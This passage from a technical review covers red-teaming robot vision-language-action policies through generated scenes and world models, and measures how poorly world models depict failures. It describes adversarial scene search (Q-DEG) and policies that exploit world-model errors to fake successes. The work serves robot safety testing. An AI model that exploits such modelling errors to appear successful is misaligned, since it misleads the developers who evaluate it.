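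*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a related system that searches a physics simulator for object positions, camera angles, lighting and colours that cause a robot arm's VLA to fail. Q-DEG runs the VLA four times in each scene, then fine-tunes it on the successful attempts. The paper reports a single round of attack and retraining.

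None of these systems generates its attacks with a learned world model. Outside driving, no published system appears to run the whole game inside one with a legged, flying or manipulating robot, although several contain parts of it:

- Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, apply unsupervised environment design inside a world model. Their agents, trained only on imagined worlds, did well in new procedurally generated environments, but the experiments did not use robots.
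- *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) alternates between training a VLA in a video world model and updating the model with the VLA's latest attempts. It has no opponent that searches for hard situations.
- *Flying on Imagination* (2026) trains a drone's policy with a world model and randomised obstacle layouts. A policy trained on a single layout reached its goal there in 99.5% of flights but had overfitted to that arrangement of obstacles.
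- StressDream searches a video world model for failures and improves a real arm's policy, but only once.

Driving research has gone further in feeding a policy's failures back into its training. *SPHINX* (2026), for example, identifies why a driving policy failed, generates new scenes that target that weakness, and retrains the policy on them.

Computing time may explain part of the gap. Q-DEG's search used 3,200 runs per method. Seo and colleagues report that their larger video model takes one to two minutes per clip, so 3,200 clips would take 53 to 107 hours on one chip, and most tasks need several clips.

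### Impossible situations

A generator that searches only for failures soon produces situations that are impossible to handle. In simulation, it might put a bowl out of the robot's reach or turn the camera to the wall. Zhao and colleagues tested this by sampling scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range. For π0-FAST, the weakest of their three vision-language-action models (VLAs), 3,200 runs produced no scene in which the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

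Regret and learnability are the general remedies. Q-DEG uses a cruder rule that scores a scene zero if all four attempts fail. It also repairs scenes that contradict the instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the bowl far from the plate, a program brings them back together with the smallest possible change.

The four-attempt rule removes hopeless scenes but also many useful ones. In the earlier example, the policy succeeds 20% of the time when a hand reaches in. It would fail four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so Q-DEG would often discard the situation with the highest regret. A policy that always fails at something fixable has no successes to learn from.

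*RoboCoEvo* (2026) offers a way around this. An AI agent identifies the current policy's recurring failures. For each kind, it writes one program to detect the failure and another to recover from it. The successful recoveries become training data, which can therefore include skills the policy does not yet have. After training, the new policy's failures guide the next round.

### Many copies of one attack

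Search programs tend to settle on the first strategy that works. Shi and colleagues found that each run of their adversary converged on one strategy. A hundred attacks from one run may therefore expose only one weakness, and *FATE-VLA* (2026) argues that developers learn little from near-identical failures. When Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward, they found other kinds of failure, such as the robot's body hitting its own front leg.

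Q-DEG builds variety into the search. It records the VLA's internal activity at the start of each run, compresses it to two numbers and uses them to place the scene on a 100 × 100 grid. Only the highest failure rate in each cell counts towards the total, so another copy of a known attack adds nothing. The table compares Q-DEG with random changes and with a search that maximises failures alone. Each figure is the average success rate over the ordinary tasks and three sets of difficult scenes, one from each method:

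| VLA | Before retraining | Random changes | Failure search alone | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG did best with all three VLAs, though it led failure search alone by less than two points for π0.5. With π0-FAST, training on scenes from the narrow search did not fix even the weaknesses that search had found. Success on held-out scenes from the same search fell from 27.9% to 24.8%.

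### Forgotten attacks

Training on the latest attack can undo the defence against an earlier one. The generator can then return to the old attack, and the cycle can repeat without making the robot safer. Retraining can also weaken ordinary skills. After Q-DEG's retraining, π0-FAST's success on the original tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%, even though the retraining data included 10% of the original training data for those tasks.

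The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, or training again on earlier scenarios. FCTS uses terrain from earlier rounds for half of each training round, leaving out any that made the policy noticeably worse. Palghat Parameswaran and colleagues did not compare this with training on new terrain alone, so the benefit of rehearsal in FCTS is unknown. Developers could measure forgetting by repeating every earlier attack after each round.

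### Attacks on the world model

If a learned world model predicts the outcomes, both the generator and the policy can exploit its mistakes. The generator can find situations in which the model wrongly predicts an accident, and the policy can find actions that avoid accidents only in the model. The second problem is more dangerous because the robot learns an escape that will fail in reality, and optimism bias makes this problem especially likely.

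*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known case from 2018, in which an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a world model of a video game learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. Modern planners, which search a world model for good actions, can exploit its errors in the same way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined 82 problems on which a planner found a plan that worked but ended with one that failed. In every case the model had scored the failing plan as better, so a longer search can make the result worse.

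One remedy is to attack the world model separately. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for valid starting states and actions that reliably cause prediction errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the model on the small changes to states and actions that most increase its error. If the training target is still the outcome recorded before the change, this could teach the model wrong outcomes for grasping, where a shift of one centimetre can turn a success into a miss.

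*World-VLA-Loop* adds each retrained VLA's latest attempts to the world model's training data before the next round, because its mistakes differ from those of earlier versions. When a scenario generator is set against the policy, developers should replay the generator's most damaging scenes and the policy's apparent escapes from them in a reference environment, and add the results to this data.

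## Whether generated failures match real ones

Generated failures often differ from real ones. Current world models reproduce the robot's movements fairly well but those of objects much less accurately. They also often show a policy failing for the wrong reason or at the wrong step. Researchers measure these differences by running the same actions or policy in both a world model and a reference environment and comparing the results.

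### Why a missed grasp becomes a catch

In most robot recordings, the gripper closes around an object and lifts it. A model can predict nearly all of these recordings correctly by learning that the object rises whenever the gripper closes, whether or not the fingers are around it. When the gripper closes beside a cup, the model still generates video of the cup rising.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that such a model combines two influences:

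p(video | scene, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, actions)

The prior reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual reflects how much the actions change it. Suppose that 99 of 100 recordings of a cup on a table end with the cup in the gripper, so the prior odds of a lift are 99 to 1. If the model has learned that a 3 cm offset divides those odds by 20, they are still about 5 to 1, and 83% of its videos will show a successful grasp. In reality the offset might make a lift impossible, but the training data contain so few misses that the model is unlikely to learn such a strong effect.

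Yang and colleagues define optimism bias as the probability that a generated video shows success when the real actions would fail. They report its complement, failure preservation, so a model that always shows the failure scores 100%. To measure it, they altered successful actions in six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and reaching too far. The table shows two sizes of DreamDojo, a robot world model, before and after further training on successful recordings of a humanoid called GR-1:

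| Model | Tasks completed, correct actions | Failures preserved, altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| 2 billion parameters, after | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 92.0% | 12.8% |

The extra training greatly improved the depiction of successful tasks, but the smaller model then preserved only half as many failures as before. The larger model was no better at preserving them. A developer who judged these models by how well they depict ordinary work would choose one that preserves fewer than half of the failures.

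Failure preservation has to be read alongside performance on correct actions, because a model that can't depict success would get a perfect score. WAN 2.1, a general video model, had the highest score at 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of tasks when told to do them correctly. It also received the failure as a written instruction, which may be easier to follow than a slightly altered list of robot movements. One version of the Cosmos model preserved 30.8% of failures when given text and 15.4% when given robot actions.

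Yang and colleagues rely on basic physics rather than recordings to decide that the altered actions should fail. A weak grip can still hold a light object, so some of the predictions they count as optimistic could be right.

### Replaying what real robots did

Duan and colleagues avoid that uncertainty in *WorldOracle* by using only actions that somebody carried out. They recorded 335 episodes, nearly ten hours, of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain a series of attempts, and roughly 40% of the attempts failed. Each world model received an episode's first image and recorded actions, and had to generate the rest without seeing another real frame.

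The benchmark scores the arm and the objects separately, from 0 to 100, by how close they are to their real positions in each frame. On the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm but 45.4 for objects over the first 30 seconds. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models scored higher for the arm than for objects. In one generated video, the arm moved much as it had in reality, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

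The models for the AgiBot G2 had trained on 1,779 episodes from the same robot, in which about 20% of attempts failed or went poorly. Including some failures in the training data is therefore not enough to make object motion accurate.

Duan and colleagues scored outcomes by having GPT-5.5 write statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table", and then check whether the generated image satisfied them. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes. Cosmos 3 fell from 53.1 to 33.4. These scores are generous because the statements also cover objects the robot never touched, so a video in which nothing moves would still earn some points. The scores also average successful and failed attempts, so they measure overall accuracy rather than optimism bias.

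Accuracy declines over time because each new clip builds on generated frames. If a cup ends up 2 cm out of place in one clip, the next grasp may miss it even though the real grasp succeeded. Cosmos 3's overall score fell from 54.0 over 30 seconds to 26.6 over full episodes, while GE-Sim 2.0's fell from 73.9 to 63.3. These drops support generating at most 32 frames before switching back to a real recording, as *XPACE* does.

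GE-Sim 2.0 may owe part of its lead to how it receives actions. It draws the planned gripper positions onto image-sized maps, which show the network where in the picture the movement should happen. But its training data also included an earlier AgiBot robot, and several of the benchmark's authors work at AgiBot. On a different robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

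### Contact that never happened

A world model can also make an object move when nothing has touched it. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used scenes from three physics simulators in which the robot moves but never makes effective contact with a chosen object. It tested whether the object stayed still in videos from six world models, each trained on the simulators' standard data. A video also counted as wrong if the robot arm failed to move.

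On average, the models passed 75.0% of the tests with an extra object away from the action. They passed 54.5% when the arm's path ran close to the object, and only 38.6% when the scene looked as if contact would occur but the robot's commands did not produce any. The models therefore relied heavily on how a scene looked, as expected from the success prior in *MiraBench*.

This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that predicted objects tend to stay where they started. Another test by Co and colleagues suggests how both findings can be true. They gave the models actions that produced one of eight kinds of interaction in the simulator, and checked whether the generated video showed the same kind. Depending on the model, the videos matched for 41–57% of taps and 23–36% of drops, but only 3–8% of cases in which the robot knocked something over. The models probably reproduce familiar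 interactions even when the actions would not cause them, and leave out unfamiliar ones that should occur. For example, a cup beside the gripper may rise when it should stay still, or remain upright when it should topple.

Optimism bias also makes a robot look more tolerant of errors than it is. In a block-stacking task, Co and colleagues disturbed the robot's actions by increasing amounts until stacking consistently failed. This happened at a disturbance of 0.05 in the physics simulator, 0.374 in the world model LingBot-VA, and 1.78 in the world model Cosmos 3 Nano, about 36 times the simulator's threshold. This was only one task, but a developer who used Cosmos 3 Nano to decide how precise that robot must be would badly overestimate its margin for error.

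The study also casts doubt on two kinds of automatic check that Li and colleagues use to filter generated failures in Dream2Fix. On unusual motions, a vision-language model classified 91.7% of generated videos as following the robot's actions, while people accepted 42.2%. Inverse dynamics models, which estimate the robot's movement from the images, made three to six times larger errors on unusual motions than on expert ones, even when the video came from the physics simulator and was therefore correct. Such checks can accept inaccurate videos of failures and reject accurate ones.

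The inaccuracies also matter for training. Co and colleagues used three world models to generate training videos for the same task from identical actions. The resulting policies succeeded in 78–86% of ordinary tests. In unusual situations, the policy trained on the most accurate model's videos succeeded 53% of the time, and the other two succeeded 34% and 21% of the time. Three models and one task are a small sample, but the policies ranked in the same order as their models did for accuracy on unusual actions.

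### How, where and when policies fail

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, go beyond fixed actions and let a policy respond to the generated frames, as it would when a developer uses a world model to test it. They compare three aspects of its failures with those in a reference environment:

- **Reason:** Did the policy plan wrongly, for instance by choosing the wrong object or skipping a step, or did it carry out the right plan badly, as in a missed grasp or a drop?
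- **Stage:** At which step, such as reaching, grasping or placing, did the attempt first go irrecoverably wrong?
- **Boundary:** Which small change to the scene turns success into failure? For example, a policy may pick up a bottle reliably until someone rotates it by another 20°.

For the reason and stage tests, the team ran each policy 50 times per task in the reference environment. That produced 1,500 runs in LIBERO (a single-arm simulator), 5,000 in RoboTwin (a two-arm simulator) and 400 on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Two experts labelled every failure, and a third settled disagreements.

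The type error is the average of two absolute differences, one between the real and predicted percentages of runs that fail through planning, and the other between the same percentages for execution. If 10% of real runs fail through planning and 30% through execution, and the model predicts 30% and 20%, the differences are 20 and 10 percentage points and the type error is 15. The stage error is the sum of the differences for all stages, expressed as fractions, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If 30% of real runs fail, all at grasping, and the model predicts that 10% fail at grasping and 20% at placing, the stage error is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

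Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations across the five RoboTwin policies. These show whether a policy that succeeds more often than the others in reality, or fails more often at a certain stage, also does so in the world model. The first row of the table shows how closely RoboTwin agreed with itself when the team repeated the runs:

| RoboTwin results | Type error (percentage points) | Stage error (0–2) | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of stage failures |
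|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, repeated | 6.1 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| DreamDojo | 22.4 | 0.67 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| BWM | 23.6 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 33.5 | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The type errors, from 15.9 to 33.5 points, come only partly from confusing one kind of failure with another. Because the shares cover all runs, a model that shows the right kinds of failure too often also gets a large error. The stage results for individual tasks are easier to interpret. In one task, the policy FastWAM had to arrange three blocks by size. In RoboTwin it failed in at least 88% of runs, with 66% of runs failing at grasping the smallest block and 16% at placing a block. In DreamDojo it failed in at least 76% of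 runs, with 6% failing at grasping the smallest block and 46% at placing one. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would collect more examples of placing blocks even though the policy needed help with grasping.

A filter can discard generated training videos in which an attempt that should fail appears to succeed, but the remaining videos can still show a different failure from the one that would really happen.

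### Missing the point where success turns to failure

To find failure boundaries, Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized an object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. In each simulator, they selected 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the policy again on these scenes and used only the new success rates for the comparison. They kept every pair, even if the new difference was smaller or reversed, so some pairs may not mark a real boundary.

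On RoboTwin, the best model for each type of change predicted the correct direction for 68.5% of changes in position, 59.0% of rotations and 75.8% of changes in size. With 20 pairs of each type, random guessing would usually score between 30% and 70%, so even the best of the seven models for each type did hardly better than chance.

In one example, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 handled a bottle successfully in every run when the bottle was rotated by −60° and in none when it was rotated by −80°. Four world models predicted a higher success rate at −80°, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

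Across the 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs), the models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of cases. This is partly because the team looked for pairs with large changes, and no prediction can overstate a fall in real success from 100% to 0%, as happened with the bottle. The size of the errors is more informative. On average, the predicted change differed from the real one by 46 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of change, whereas two sets of real simulator runs differed by two points or less.

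These errors are a particular problem for adversarial search when it looks for the smallest change that makes a policy fail. If the world model puts the boundary between success and failure in the wrong place, the search can return harmless scenes and miss dangerous ones nearby.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Some world models rank policies very accurately, as the Veo simulator did in ordinary scenes. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the HF-WM model predicted success rates for six policies, with 90 runs each, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.983 with the actual rates. However, HF-WM replayed each policy's recorded actions instead of letting the policy respond to the generated frames. Those actions can hint at what really happened, since a robot that has dropped a cup may reach for it again.

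A ranking uses only one number per policy, its success rate S, which hides how the failures divide up:

1 − S = share failing at grasping + share failing at carrying + share failing at placing + …

Different mixes of failures can produce the same success rate. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real runs, and every failure is a dropped cup. A world model predicts 70%, 50% and 30%, and in every failure it shows the robot reaching for the wrong cup. Its success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but someone watching its videos might conclude that the policies misunderstand instructions, when the real problem is their grip. The ranking probably stays correct because a worse policy moves less precisely or hesitates more, so it fails more often even under the wrong physics.

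In the *WorldFailBench* results, DW05 had by far the best correlation for success rates, 0.60, but its correlation for the stages at which policies failed was only 0.05. Most of the other models did poorly on both. The benchmark calculates correlations separately for each task, which is a harder test than comparing success rates averaged over many tasks, because errors on different tasks can cancel out in an average.

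A developer can therefore use a well-tested world model to choose between two versions of a policy, but still needs real runs to find out what to fix. For training on generated failures, the details of each failure matter more than how the policies rank.

### Results on a real humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of a policy on each of two tasks, in which a G1 humanoid with dexterous hands swept rubbish into a dustpan or put clothes in a basket. Real success rates ranged from 28% to 78%. Six world models had average type errors of 9 to 24 percentage points and stage errors of 0.34 to 0.83.

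The best of these results are better than those in RoboTwin, but the comparison is not fair. Each G1 task has only four stages, while some RoboTwin tasks have twelve and so have more room for mismatches. The team also did not repeat the G1 runs to see how much the real robot's failures vary by chance.

No model was consistently good. A2World located failures most accurately overall, but its correlations for stage failures and failure types were 0.47 and 0.51 for sweeping, and 0.05 and −0.21 for clothes. With only four policy versions, a correlation between unrelated numbers exceeds 0.5 about a quarter of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of which model is best. The boundary test took place only in simulation, so it is unknown whether world models would find the G1's failure boundaries any more accurately.

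### Too pessimistic and too optimistic at once

The success rates that the Gemini Robotics Team predicted with their Veo simulator were lower than the real ones, which seems to conflict with the evidence of optimism bias. But optimism bias concerns only the runs that fail in reality, while a predicted success rate covers all runs. Let p be the real success rate, m the share of real successes that the model shows as failures, and b the share of real failures that it shows as successes. Then:

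predicted success rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)b

A model with m = 30% and b = 50% predicts a success rate of 66% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) for a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time, and 56% for one that really succeeds 30% of the time. The two errors cancel out when the real success rate p is b/(b + m), or 62.5%. The same model can thus underrate good policies and overrate bad ones, even though it hides half of all real failures in both cases. Veo's low predictions do not rule out optimism bias. To check for it, the team would have to look separately at the runs that failed on the real robot.

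A policy probably also succeeds less often when it responds to generated frames. If an object blurs or changes shape as the gripper approaches, the policy may react to the distorted image and miss. Veo's difficulty with small objects and contact could cause such failures. *MiraBench* and *WorldOracle* fix the actions in advance, so the policy cannot react to errors in the video.

*WorldFailBench* reports extreme cases of pessimism. In a LIBERO task that begins with picking up a tin of soup, three policies failed at that step in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, but in 100%, 100% and 98% of runs in DreamDojo. The developers had fine-tuned all the world models on expert demonstrations, so training on successes does not guarantee high predicted success rates.

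Overly pessimistic world models also fail to show where a policy starts to fail. Rotating a book from 40° to 50° lowered a policy's success rate in LIBERO from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles. No model correctly predicted the direction of more than 17.5% of the changes of any type in LIBERO, partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong.

### Liquids, cloth and harder hazards

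Generated hazards involve more than rigid objects, but there is little evidence on other materials, of which water and cloth are the best covered. In *WorldOracle*, models generally scored higher on outcomes for pouring water than for other tasks, while picking up fruit was the weakest task for GE-Sim 2.0. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because a cup is larger and easier to locate than a piece of fruit. The outcome test checks only whether the coloured liquid was transferred or spilled, not how far it splashed or whether it reached a nearby laptop.

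*ACWM-Phys* (2026) provides a more controlled test for materials such as rope, cloth and loose particles. Its eight simulated environments include test scenes that differ from the training data in one respect, such as a larger cloth or more particles. A developer can use these scenes to check whether a model has learned how cloth behaves or only how one cloth looked.

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) keep the visible scene nearly the same and change the physics. In their simulations, a ball hits a cup holding different amounts of liquid, a robot pushes a wall at different heights, and another robot pours liquids as thin as water or as thick as honey. Pushing a wall near the top may tip it over, while the same push lower down makes it slide. Thorpe and colleagues found that video models produced continuations that looked coherent but broke the rules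 of contact, fluids or soft materials.

*WorldOracle*, *WorldFailBench*, *MiraBench* and *WorldSimProbe* do not score breaking glass, fire, burns or the force of a blow to a person. Outside these benchmarks, Lai and colleagues found that general video systems rarely show a fire as the consequence of an action, and Pan and colleagues found that tissue in surgical videos deforms inconsistently. *WorldOracle* shows human hands handling objects, but not being struck by a robot. The models reproduced the hands' appearance poorly, with a best score of 39.7 out of 100, although none had trained on the benchmark's recordings of hands. High scores for moving fruit or hanging towels therefore do not justify trusting a generated video of a knife touching skin.

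### What a camera does not record

Some hazards depend on quantities that do not appear in an image. A pan at 20°C can look the same as one at 200°C, and a glass can look the same whether the gripper squeezes it gently or almost hard enough to break it. An opaque mug may be empty or full of hot coffee.

Even a perfect video model cannot distinguish situations that give it the same inputs. At best, it can reproduce the mix of outcomes in its training data. If one pan in 50 in that data was hot enough to melt a plastic bowl, about 2% of the model's videos should show melting, whether the pan in front of the robot is hot or cold. Steering the model can make the bowl melt in a generated video, but this gives no information about the real pan's temperature.

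Force is hard to estimate from video even after contact. A dent or a recoil gives some indication, but a light touch and a painful blow from a hard gripper may look alike. Low frame rates make this worse because the moment of impact can fall between frames. On the G1, five of the six world models generated five frames per second. At that rate, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm between frames.

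Additional sensor readings would supply part of the missing information. GE-Sim 2.0 already predicts the robot's joint and gripper readings along with the video, and a model could in principle predict touch, motor current or temperature in the same way. It would need training data with those measurements recorded during accidents, and such recordings are even scarcer than videos of accidents.

Thorpe and colleagues propose choosing a physical model to suit each question. To predict whether a bowl will melt, a system would need the pan's temperature and the plastic's melting point, but not a realistic image of the kitchen. If the temperature is unknown, the system should measure it, work with a range of possible values, or give a conditional answer, such as "the bowl will melt if the pan is above a certain temperature." Building a system that chooses the right quantities and equations by itself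 is still an open problem.

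## Teaching world models how failures unfold

World models depict failures poorly largely because their training data contain few of them, so several teams have tried to improve existing models with further training. Some take examples of failure from physics simulators, from robots playing unattended, or from robots carrying out altered actions. Two others reward a model for generating plausible results and use no recordings of failure.

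### Spoiling good grasps in a simulator

Zhao and colleagues present a repair method, WorldReforge, in *Beyond the Happy Path*, the study in which none of five pretrained models predicted object motion much better than a copy of the first frame. Two of them, DreamDojo and LingBot-VA, did worse than the copy. They also predicted the gripper's position no better than the copy did, so they were hardly following the robot's actions, and their scores are weak evidence about failed grasps in particular. The three Cosmos models did follow the gripper, so their poor object predictions are better evidence that they had not learned how contact affects objects.

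Zhao and colleagues created the missing examples by disturbing successful grasps in a physics simulator. They shifted the gripper in 51,964 runs, rotated it in 5,720 and mistimed its closing in 4,356. The simulator calculated each outcome, so a disturbed grasp that still worked went into the dataset as a success. The 62,125 simulated runs cover 96 objects, and 13,577 of the runs involve a failure. The training set consists of 25,600 short segments, about 45% of them from failures.

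### Two extra training signals

A video model normally learns by reducing its average error over the whole picture. If a cup and its surroundings fill 2% of the picture, they make up only 2% of that average, and a model can score well while getting the cup wrong. WorldReforge adds a second error, called Interaction Alignment, for the region around the objects:

L_region = Σ Mₚ (ẑₚ − zₚ)² / Σ Mₚ

Here zₚ is the true compressed video at position p, and ẑₚ is the model's estimate. Mₚ is 1 inside a box around an object, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 at the edges. Dividing by the sum of M makes a small object count as much as a large one.

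The other signal, Surface Correspondence, teaches the model to follow the same physical points as an object moves. The simulator supplies the true position p of up to 16 surface points in each later frame from the wrist camera. For each point, the program takes the video network's internal features at the starting position and compares them with the features at every position xⱼ in the later frame. The predicted position is an average that favours the best matches:

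p̂ = Σ wⱼ xⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(similarityⱼ / 0.1)

The error L_track is essentially the root-mean-square distance between p̂ and p. If a mug turns, the network can lower this error only by representing the handle in a similar way before and after the turn. The complete objective is:

L = L_video + r (λ₁ L_region + λ₂ L_track)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two signals, and r phases them in early in training. The program uses both signals only during training, so they don't slow down video generation. L_track relies on each point staying fixed to a rigid object, so it would need a different form for cloth or spilled coffee.

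### Uneven gains

Zhao and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary training on the same data. The table gives the average object error in pixels, on an image 640 pixels wide. The copied first frame has an error of 9.38:

| Model | Before | New data only | New data and both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

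Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 28.2%, and the new training data alone accounted for most of the drop. On nine objects absent from that data, the error fell by 35.0%, from 9.86 to 6.41 pixels. This percentage was larger than for familiar objects because the error on new objects started higher. The final error on familiar objects was similar, at 6.57 pixels, which is good evidence that the model did not just memorise particular objects.

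Training designed to teach failure improved Cosmos3 Nano less on failures than on other events. Its object error fell by 21% on clips involving a failure (from 9.44 to 7.48 pixels) and by 37% on the rest (from 8.67 to 5.47), which widened the gap between the two from 0.8 to 2.0 pixels. A developer who uses the repaired model should still trust its predictions of success more than its predictions of failure.

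DreamDojo's object error rose even though its gripper error fell from 9.54 to 7.61 pixels. The original model may have left everything roughly in place, which usually keeps the error low over a short clip. Once the model began to respond to the robot's actions, it may have moved objects in the wrong direction.

A further test used 100 pairs of runs that began with the same image but followed different actions, A and B. It measured how well a model predicts the difference between the two results:

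E = mean of [ (predicted B − predicted A) − (real B − real A) ]²

Before training, Cosmos3 Nano had a larger error than a baseline that copies the first frame and so predicts no difference. WorldReforge reduced the model's error by 43.3%, to well below that baseline. This matters for generating failures because the model has to show a marker slipping under one set of actions and rising under another.

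These clips all last about one second, and in two-thirds of them the object moves less than 14 mm. The tests therefore cover the start of a failure, such as a nudge or a tilt, but not a complete one, such as a cup rolling off the table.

### What failures and successes each teach

In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Cosmos3 Nano on 1,536 segments each and varied only the mixture. They separated failures in which the gripper had closed at least partly from those in which it stayed open. The figures are object errors in pixels:

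| Training mixture | Closed-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding | All test clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 | 9.07 |
| Successful holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

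Training only on successful holding produced about two-thirds of the best overall improvement. Much of that gain probably came from the model adapting to the simulator's images and action format, which it could do with any data from that simulator. But training only on successes made predictions of closed-gripper failures worse than before. Similarly, in *MiraBench*, DreamDojo preserved fewer failures after training on successful recordings.

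Replacing half of the successes with 768 closed-gripper failures reduced the prediction error on closed-gripper failures by 18.0%. It also reduced the error on open-gripper failures, by more than training on open-gripper failures did. However, the model predicted held objects slightly less accurately, and the success-only mixture remained best for these. A model needs failures to learn how a loose object responds to a push, but it also needs successes to learn that a firmly held object stays in the hand.

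The improvement on real video was small. Zhao and colleagues measured it with PSNR, a score for pixel accuracy on which one extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error. Cosmos3 Nano gained 1.04 decibels on DROID and 0.68 on 100 clips of real failures. Within DROID, successful attempts again gained more than failed ones (1.34 decibels against 0.92). PSNR covers the whole picture, so better prediction of the arm could explain part of the gain. LingBot-VA's PSNR also rose, but the share of its real-failure videos without an obvious visual defect fell from 83% to 58%.

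Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved model, leaving robot control to future work. WorldReforge is therefore evidence of better prediction, but its effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

### Robots that make their own mistakes

Real robots can supply physically accurate failures if they are allowed to make mistakes. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) had a robot arm play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a VLA attempts it. The vision-language model varies the wording of its proposals because unfamiliar phrases make the VLA behave erratically, which produces slips, collisions and missed grasps. Joint limits prevent drastic movements. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model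 prompts the robot to bring it back.

The models learn by ordinary video prediction. Most play is uneventful movement, so Yin and colleagues also tried a curriculum that starts with scenes resembling successful demonstrations and gradually adds stranger ones. They tested the models on more than 500 real clips, measuring error by how different the predicted and real frames look to a neural network. Six hours of robot play reduced this error by 18% for missed grasps and 13% for slips compared with six hours of human demonstrations, but by only 2% for successes. Thirty hours of play brought the reduction for slips to 20%.

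PlayWorld's gains are concentrated in failures, unlike WorldReforge's. The two results are hard to compare because PlayWorld's measure covers the whole image, while WorldReforge's tracks the object. But PlayWorld also predicted the success rates of 18 policies with a correlation of 0.88, so its improvements were large enough to affect how attempts ended.

PlayWorld also provides direct evidence that a better world model can improve a policy. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside the world model to improve a policy first trained on fewer than ten demonstrations, and its success on the real robot rose by up to 65%. When the policy practised in a model trained on demonstrations instead of play, it learned to exploit false successes, and its real performance could fall. The play involved bowls, soft toys, blocks and a towel, so the model learned nothing from it about knives or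 hot pans.

### Altered actions with verified results

*World Models Dream of Success* presents CureWM, a method that produces failures in a controlled way instead of relying on those that happen to occur during robot play. Xu and colleagues alter successful demonstrations by increasing amounts, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper early. They run every altered version in a simulator or on a real arm, and keep both the failures and the attempts that still succeed. The world model then trains on these recordings with its original objective.

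The simulation experiments used 242 failures and 580 altered attempts that had succeeded. The model being repaired, Cosmos Policy, predicts a score for how likely an attempt is to succeed. Before the repair, it gave 80% of unseen failures a score above 0.5, while four repaired copies did so for 30% to 43%. In the copy with the lowest rate, however, false alarms on successful attempts rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the apparent gain came from predicting failure more often in general. On a set of longer tasks, the model rarely predicted success for failed attempts, but only because it predicted failure for almost every attempt, including 99% of the successful ones.

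When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure without checking the outcome, the model also gave low scores to successful actions. Dream2Fix relies on filters to confirm failures that are never carried out, so some of its labels could be wrong in the same way.

The choice of failures also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 140 altered demonstrations that failed and another on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts. The first copy scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, while the second scored them 0.014 higher. An altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, which may help the model learn what the change in action caused. This explanation remains unproven because the two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures.

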